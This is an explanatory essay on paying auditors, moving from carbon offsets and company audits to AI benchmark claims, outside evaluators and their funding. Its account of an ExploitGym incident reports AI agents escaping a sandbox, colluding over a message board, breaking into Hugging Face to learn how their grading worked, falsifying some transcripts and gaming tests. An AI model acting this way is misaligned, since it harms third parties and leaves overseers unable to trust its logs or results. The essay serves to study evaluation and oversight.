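A company can buy carbon credits to offset its emissions. Each credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project, such as one protecting a forest, has kept out of the atmosphere. The project's developer hires and pays an auditor approved by the registry that issues the credits. The largest registry in the voluntary market is Verra, a private organisation in Washington.

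Credits are hard to audit because their number depends on what would have happened without the project. Suppose a developer says that loggers would have cleared 1,000 hectares of forest, and satellite images show that they cleared only 200. The developer claims credit for saving 800. If loggers would in fact have cleared only 300 hectares, the project saved 100, and seven-eighths of the credits are worthless. An auditor could measure the forest correctly and still approve them. A second engineer can check a pollution reading, but nobody can observe how much forest loggers would have cleared without the project.

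Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that auditing can't fix carbon offsets. They write that more than 80 percent of issued credits might not reflect real reductions, and they blame the structure of the system more than individual auditors. In a longer paper, they examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. According to the climate news site Drilled, auditors had carried out 305 audits of these projects, and Verra's staff had reviewed the results. Of Verra's 33 approved auditors, 21 had taken part in at least one of the audits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) puts the share at 64 percent of the auditors still active in December 2024.

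Verra objected, in *Beyond the Headlines*, that the researchers had picked 95 projects they already knew to be overstated, out of the 2,485 it had registered. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the study to say how often auditors fail, because a sample made up entirely of failures can't show that. The study's 64 percent figure is the share of all active auditors who had approved at least one of the 95 projects. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) misreports it as the share of auditors on these projects who missed the flaws.

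The 64 percent is also less damning than it sounds, because with 305 audits divided among 33 auditors, most of the auditors would probably appear on the list even if bad audits were spread across the industry by chance. But the figure counts against the idea that a few rogue firms were responsible, so striking off the worst auditors would probably not be enough. Repeated audits did not catch the problem either.

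Changing who pays might help with some of these errors, because auditors who depend on developers have a reason to accept optimistic assumptions. But it would not supply the missing measurement, so a back-check of a carbon project would mostly repeat the same guesswork. Someone could compare the project with similar unprotected forests, but that research takes years.

Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* reports an objection from some people in the industry that the criticism is out of date, because much of the market now uses ratings, which grade a project's risk on a scale instead of passing or failing it. A grade can express doubt better than a pass can, but a rating agency still has to estimate what would have happened without the project, and someone still has to pay the agency.

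### Company accounts and the inspection of auditors

Company accounts are the strongest case for letting the audited party pay. US companies pay their auditors, but the law restricts this relationship much more than it does for garages or carbon auditors. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who audits them. The Act also requires lead partners to rotate and bans auditors from selling bookkeeping, financial system design and several other services to the companies they audit. Investors can sue over a bad audit.

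The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others every three years. Its inspectors check the files of selected audits to see whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions. The board can punish firms and individual auditors, and a bad inspection result can reduce an auditor's pay and chances of promotion.

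*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) tests whether inspections improve audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. An auditor who finds a serious weakness in these controls must issue an adverse opinion. By 2009 adverse opinions had become less common, and US regulators suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. The paper cites research showing that, of the companies that later corrected their accounts, only 32 percent had disclosed a related weakness while the accounts were wrong.

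From 2010 the inspectors gave these audits special attention. DeFond and Lennox calculated how often the inspectors criticised each firm and then looked at the opinions the firm issued afterwards. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0 percent after a report with few criticisms (the 10th percentile) and 5.2 percent after one with many (the 90th). The analysis adjusted for lasting differences between audit firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

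After critical inspections, firms became more likely to give adverse opinions to companies whose accounts did contain material errors. This suggests that they were getting better at finding real problems, not just issuing more adverse opinions to everyone because they were nervous. Fees also rose at the firms that the board inspected every year, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work, but did not rise significantly at the smaller firms.

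Some governments do not let the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect their auditors, even those that audit companies selling shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls, whether or not their country had its own audit regulator. Countries that bar US inspectors may differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

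Investors seem to trust inspected audits more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that inspections began at different times for different auditors to study their effect. Share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began. This measures what investors believed, and only indirectly whether the accounts became more accurate.

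Inspections do not seem to work by driving clients away from bad auditors. Lennox and Pittman examined 483 inspection reports and found that negative ones did not reduce a firm's market share, according to the trade magazine CFO. Clients either trusted the firm to improve or did not find the reports informative. This weakens the argument that reputation keeps paid auditors honest, at least for reputation based on inspection reports. The threat of penalties and the effect on auditors' own careers more likely explain the improvement.

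Whether auditors can predict an inspection also matters. Audit firms inspect some of their own audits, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that teams often knew which ones their firm would pick and worked harder on those. After a good result, they returned to their previous level of effort, but after a bad one they also worked harder on that client's later audits. Gujarat's auditors could not tell which readings the engineers would repeat, so they had a reason to take care with all of them.

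### Selling other services to the same client

The evidence for banning auditors from selling other services to companies they audit is weaker than the evidence for inspections. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that later had to correct their accounts for the years 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. They found no significant sign that companies had more corrections if they bought computer systems or internal audit work from their auditors, both of which Sarbanes-Oxley later banned. There was some sign of more corrections among companies that bought a miscellaneous category of services. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, possibly because the auditors learned more about the business.

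None of this proves that the banned services were harmless, because companies chose which services to buy, and many bad accounts are never discovered. The temptation to be lenient can be strong when the other business is worth far more than the audit, as in emissions testing. A New York garage earned $11 or $27 from a test, but could hope for service and repair work worth thousands of dollars a year from the same customer. Short and colleagues cite other research by Pierce and Toffel that found auditors more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell additional services. Someone hiring an auditor should therefore look at everything the auditor sells or hopes to sell to the audited party, since a modest, fixed audit fee may be only a small part of the money involved.

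### Why some paid auditors are stricter than others

The markets differ in ways that help explain how strict their auditors are.

| Market | How false passes come to light | Who is harmed | Can the client shop around? | What the auditor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories, old system | Rarely, since the regulator hardly used the reports | Neighbours | Yes | A licence, in theory |
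| Car tests | Rarely, mostly through state audits | People who breathe the air | Yes, very easily | A licence |
| Carbon credits | Through research, often years later | Buyers and the climate | Yes, among approved auditors | The registry's approval |
| Factory labour audits | Through accidents, complaints or journalists | Workers | Rarely, if the brand chooses the auditor | The brand's business |
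| Bond ratings | Through defaults, often years later | Investors | Yes, among a few agencies | Investors' trust |
| Company accounts | Through corrections, bankruptcies and inspections | Shareholders and lenders | Yes, but a change is public | Lawsuits, penalties, careers |

Gujarat's old system did badly in every column, so its rate of false passes is probably near the high end for auditors paid by the party they audit. It would be a mistake to assume that company accounts are equally unreliable. Car tests and carbon credits are closer to Gujarat's system.

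The people harmed by a false pass can discipline an auditor only if they find out about it and have some power over the auditor. Shareholders lose money when accounts are wrong, and they can sue. A driver whose dirty car passes an emissions test is better off, while the people who breathe the exhaust don't know which garage passed it. The buyer of a bad carbon credit is nominally a victim, but a buyer who mainly wants to advertise that it is carbon neutral may not look closely at a cheap credit.

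Competition between auditors makes audits less reliable if clients can shop for leniency. The clearest evidence comes from New York's garages, but Bennett and colleagues also cite a study in which bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. So a regulator that licenses more auditors to lower prices may also get more false passes. It can avoid this by letting auditors compete to join a list and then assigning them to clients itself, as the Gujarat experiment did. Another option is to require disclosure. Listed US companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one, so investors can ask why the auditor left.

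Severe penalties do little to deter auditors who don't expect them to be enforced, as under Gujarat's old system. US audit firms face regular inspections as well as penalties, and auditors know what happened to Arthur Andersen. But these firms have worked under all of these rules at once since 2002, so it is hard to say how well any one rule would work alone. The evidence is strongest for inspections, but they are among the more expensive safeguards because they require paying skilled people to review the auditors' work.

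## Comparing AI developers' own results with outside measurements

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Like a completion report, these scores come from the people who did the work, but they can be much cheaper to check than a road because an outsider can often rerun the test. For a few prominent claims, readers can now compare the developer's figure with an outside one, as Olken could for each village road.

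A model's score depends partly on how it is tested. Testers use software, called a harness, that gives the model each task, stores its notes and provides it with tools. They also choose the version of the model, the tasks, and how much computing power the model may use on each answer. Two honest teams can make these choices differently and get very different results. A developer's figure can be higher than an outsider's because the settings differed, because the developer selected its most flattering result, or because someone made a mistake.

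### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model and said that it could solve over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next-best model solved about 2 percent. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, tested the released version and found that it solved about 10 percent, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports.

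The headline claim was about two and a half times the outside measurement. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disclosed at the launch that the number came from internal runs with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10 percent, but few people noticed this agreement because OpenAI had led with the higher number.

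Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs and could not say what caused the gap between OpenAI's score and its own. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible causes: a more powerful harness inside OpenAI, more computing power per problem, or a different set of problems. The model had also changed. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation also found the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview on a separate set of reasoning puzzles.

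There was a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI got 32 percent on FrontierMath (discussed in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*), while Epoch got 11 percent in its own run. Epoch again suspected that the harness, the computing power or the choice of problems explained the difference, and said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI either. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding.

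OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. There is no sign that OpenAI broke the promise. If o3 had memorised the solutions, the released model would probably have scored well above 10 percent. But readers who saw the 25 percent score in December 2024 could not have ruled out memorisation, and most didn't know it was a possibility.

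The 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI never receives are a sensible safeguard, because a model that does much better on the other 250 may have seen the answers. But a set of 50 can reveal only a large difference. A model that can solve 10 percent of such problems would get five of the 50 right on average, and could easily get three or seven by chance. Epoch would probably notice if the same model scored 25 percent on the other 250, but not if it scored 15 percent.

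### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games it does not publish, using two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

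| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history to make it fit. Astra did far better on the adapter with no extra reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning, so the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

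OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 percent. According to a footnote, the harness used for this score changes two settings to better match real-world use. ARC Prize ran the model both with and without these changes, so OpenAI is not the only source for the 99.9 percent. But without the changes, Astra got less than two-thirds of the maximum score, so the claim of saturation holds on only one of the two harnesses.

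ARC Prize considers both results valid answers to different questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare when all of them get the same minimal setup, which is the comparison someone needs when choosing between two companies' models. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which may be more useful to a business that has already decided to use Astra through OpenAI's own products.

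OpenAI's launch table makes it easy to mistakenly compare scores from different harnesses. It lists Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this comparison spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, both from the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had good reason to know how much the settings mattered, because five weeks before the launch it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that changing them alone raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

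However, that earlier article makes a fair criticism of the outside test. ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. ChatGPT does neither, so the test understated what a customer would get. An outside measurement can be wrong too, and a developer that thinks so should be able to show why, as OpenAI did here. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses, clearly labelled. A drawback of the adapter is that ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning it preserves.

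### How much of the gap was selection

| Claim | Developer's figure | Outside figure | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath, headline | Over 25% | About 10% | More computing power, a prerelease model, perhaps different problems |
| o3 on FrontierMath, lower figure | About 10% | About 10% | No gap |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | Unclear, probably settings |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% or 99.9% | Choice of harness |

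As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI got the scores it reported, and none of these gaps looks like the result of invented readings, as in Gujarat. Different settings produced the two scores, and the public mostly heard the higher one because of selective reporting. A buyer can guard against this by asking the developer for its lowest and highest recent scores on the same benchmark, with the settings for each. OpenAI says the scores in its Astra table are the highest at any level of effort. This hardly matters on the adapter, where every level scored above 96 percent, but on the Standard harness the scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 depending on the level.

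These few cases were not chosen at random, and all of them involve OpenAI. They are well known partly because the figures disagreed, and journalists have little reason to write about scores that match. The cases can show how a gap arises, but not how often developers overstate their results or whether OpenAI does so more than its rivals. To find that out, someone would have to pick claims at random from many developers' announcements and rerun the tests behind them, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat.

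### Two reports on the Hugging Face breach

Outsiders cannot rerun an accident the way they can rerun a benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account of the incident on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research published theirs the same day. Forlini (2026) gives the reports' lengths as 37 and 91 pages in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

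| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Investigators | OpenAI, with outside advisers | Three researchers, on site for six days |
| Records | OpenAI's own systems | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages, supplied by OpenAI |
| Detection and response | Included | Out of scope |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about how the work was done. The researchers took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then for two more visits after they pointed out gaps in the data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request more records, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the unreleased model behind most of the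 attack, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers as well.

The extra visits improved the evidence. OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way can show what attackers did, but are little help in estimating how many agents joined in or stayed out. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, meant to capture every agent that had used the agents' main message board.

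METR's team then tested whether the collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. It was a good check, but it compared one set of OpenAI's records with another. Hugging Face's records were better for this purpose because OpenAI had not supplied them. Those records confirmed at least the date on which the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems.

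On the forum LessWrong, where a version of the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter thought this way of investigating would "fail catastrophically" in a more serious case. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice. Both have a point, since OpenAI was forthcoming but the investigation depended on its openness.

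### What the outside investigators added

METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR's researchers also gave a different account of the motive from OpenAI's technical report, which describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. They found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's shorter article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also states that most agents already had the right answer. The difference matters for prevention because securing the answers better would not have removed the motive METR described.

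The two reports are hard to reconcile on log tampering. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's team found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The alterations were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The two reports may describe different logs or different attempts. METR's researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so neither report settles the question.

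Two figures for the ExploitGym benchmark also appear to conflict. OpenAI says its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 percent are impossible to solve in the intended way. Both can be true if the models sometimes reached the right answer by a route the task did not allow, which is plausible because OpenAI's marking software did not check the route.

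Only OpenAI's report covers the company's own conduct, and it contains some damaging admissions. An internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. If OpenAI had wanted only to protect its reputation, it could have left out the two earlier warnings. But it had excluded its own conduct from the outside investigation, so METR's team could not check whether there had been other warnings. Forlini also points out that the report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

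Where the two reports agree, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both rely on OpenAI's records, and METR's findings informed OpenAI's report.

### When a second measurement is not independent

If a benchmark contains bad questions, or questions the model has already seen in training, an outsider who reruns it will repeat the developer's error. New questions can help reveal such errors. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and 39 percent on a version that OpenAI built from flaws discovered in the previous three months. The new flaws may simply have been harder, but repeating only the original test would not have revealed the gap.

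Records supplied by the developer create a similar problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading evidence by who could have altered it without detection. It ranks logs held by the developer one step above an agent's description of its own actions because it assumes the agent can't change the logs, but in the Hugging Face case some agents had changed them. The paper also distinguishes between whether a record is genuine and how much it covers, since a genuine log may record only part of what happened. An evaluator should therefore find out how the developer selected the records and what it left out.

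A model may also behave differently during a test, like a factory that runs its filters only when an auditor visits, and repeating the test would then give the same misleading result. The ExploitGym agents reasoned at length about how they would be marked, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". In this case it made their behaviour worse. They spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's software did not perform. A model that expects a penalty for misconduct might instead behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

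After the breach, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model faced with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, which resembles an incident the company had good reason to train against. If Astra has learned to recognise this kind of test, another team that repeats it will also get zero. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, so it is harder for an evaluator to tell from that reasoning whether Astra has recognised a test.

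### The chance that two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose reviewer A misses a fault with probability pA and reviewer B with probability pB. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for the chance that both miss it:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The first part is the chance if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. The second part adds the effect of any correlation between their mistakes. The correlation ρ is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and, for two equally good reviewers, 1 when they always miss the same things.

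If each reviewer misses 20 percent of faults, pA and pB are both 0.2. The first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the square root is 0.16, so the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, adding the second reviewer reduces the share of faults missed from 20 percent to 4 percent. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the share falls only to 12 percent, and if the correlation is 1, the second reviewer finds no faults that the first missed.

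Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. Ghanem and Al-Bander model the correlation as coming from components that the reviewers share, such as the same underlying AI model. In the example with ρ = 0.5, all such reviewers share a blind spot that contains about 11 percent of faults. A third reviewer would reduce the missed faults from 12 percent to 11.2 percent, and a hundred reviewers would still miss at least 11.1 percent. Adding one reviewer with unrelated blind spots would help more than adding many similar ones.

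The paper cites research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 by the paper's formula. So using models from different companies does not guarantee independent opinions. The paper also describes a well-known experiment in which human programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, presumably because some inputs were hard for everyone.

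### AI agents that read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR's researchers gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved.

The agents made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an action it described was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second Sol agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. METR's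 team saw no sign that Sol was lying to protect the other agents, but could not rule it out.

The second opinion came from the same model as the first and did not protect against the first one's error. This does not measure how closely Sol's judgments correlate with those of the agents it was reading, and a different model might have been just as lenient. METR's researchers say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. A model from another developer would have been a better choice for the second reading, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product process its confidential transcripts. People could instead have read a random sample of the transcripts in full, which would have taken longer but given some idea of how often the AI readers were wrong.

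## Choosing and paying an evaluator of an AI system

METR's researchers charged OpenAI nothing for investigating the Hugging Face breach, because donors already paid their salaries. Few evaluators can afford to work that way. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but nobody had settled who would pay for it. The table shows the main options.

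| Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who could stop the money after a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Charitable donors | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | The donors |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund | The contributing companies, if they can leave |
| A government | The government | Ministers or the legislature |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer, at its own risk |
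| The developer, using a licensed evaluator | The developer, from an official list | The developer |

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Six days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such evaluators in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The evaluators will try to make the models misbehave, test their safeguards, and assess whether the models act as people intend. The evaluators will have roughly the same access as an employee.

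Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". This spending forecast should not be read as the price of the evaluations.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but it wrote in the announcement, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources," as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

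Anthropic went ahead anyway because of the "importance and urgency of this work". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements until a pooled fund exists. The agreement leaves Accenture free to evaluate other developers. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how large businesses use AI.

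There is a reasonable case for a developer paying its evaluator, since the developer has the money now and evaluators need salaries. Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work". If Anthropic had waited for an ideal fund to pay evaluators, it might have released several more models before Faculty's evaluators started work.

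The more serious problem is the other business between Anthropic and Accenture. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on it (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the companies' press releases, which did not mention the conflict (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

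Accenture could lose consulting work as well as the evaluation fee if it reported a fault. Even if Anthropic did not retaliate, a report that Claude was unsafe would make Accenture's own Claude projects harder to sell. New York's garages had a similar problem because they also did repairs.

Accenture has other business that a scandal would put at risk. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), and it hopes to sell evaluations to other developers too. But this risk protects readers only if someone can discover that an evaluator passed a system it should have failed, and most of what an embedded evaluator sees is confidential.

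### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets three conditions for an evaluator's finances: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, they should have no other significant business with it, and none of its pay or other rewards should depend on what it finds.

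Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business. There is no sign that it fails the other two.

The letter calls for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will still have money after an unflattering report, but it does not forbid developers to pay their evaluators. Anthropic could therefore pay an evaluator directly and still meet the conditions, if it chose a firm that did not also sell Claude projects and it guaranteed the money for a fixed term. Such a guarantee would be stronger than an expectation of investing $1 billion.

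Some of the signatories could benefit from a rule against other business, because it would exclude many large consultancies. They include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Vals AI, small evaluation organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work. The condition is still sensible, but it would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide can do the job, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom and also signed the letter.

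Anthropic published its own criteria in October. Evaluators should hold no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture could plausibly meet this test while failing the Forum's, because a firm that large can have a lot to lose from a client without depending on that client to survive.

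### METR and the limits of working unpaid

METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists foundations, individual donors and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

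With that much money, METR can afford to turn down a developer's fee. Its bigger problem is finding people. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In October, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic, which had earlier said that METR would fund such a pilot itself.

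Most evaluators can't count on donations of this size. Founders Pledge describes grants to smaller groups, including $500,000 to FAR.AI, partly to test whether models manipulate people, and $200,000 to Apart Research. Donors can also lose interest or change priorities, and an evaluator that relies on them has to keep persuading them that its work matters.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). The tie to investors is harder to establish. In a widely read post, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help finance two philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the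 claim without verifying it.

Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the two organisations, says it did not receive the shares. METR's public list of supporters names neither organisation, but the list ends with "many others", so either could still be a supporter. If the whole chain were true, METR would have a donor whose charitable funds grow when Anthropic does well. That would be worth disclosing, but it would not show that the donor had influenced any finding.

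Personal ties are better documented. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR (Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

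METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. Its rule on donations has become stricter. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier forum post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

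Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. A rule barring anyone who has ever known someone at an AI company would leave few qualified evaluators.

METR depends on developers for unreleased models and free computing power, and this dependence matters more than most of these ties. METR has written that it gives them an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with developers. If METR angered a developer, it would lose no fee, but it might lose the access it needs for its research.

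An evaluator that takes no fee may still be unable to conduct a proper audit, as METR's early history shows. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude in its early pilot work. Confidentiality agreements covered all of that work, and METR had no right to disclose its findings. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

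A developer has one fewer way to influence an evaluator it doesn't pay, but several others remain. Donations can also bias an evaluator in the opposite direction. Donors motivated by fear of an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by alarming results, and the evaluator could come to share their expectations without noticing. Critics have not shown that any of METR's findings are wrong, but readers cannot confirm the findings from METR's disclosures.

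Readers would learn more from a second measurement than from more argument about METR's friends and donors. Anthropic now has agreements with one evaluator it pays and one it doesn't. It could ask both to assess the same model on the same question, and publish both answers before either team sees the other's. One comparison would prove little, particularly since Anthropic chose both evaluators, but a consistent difference over several models would be informative.

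### A pooled industry fund

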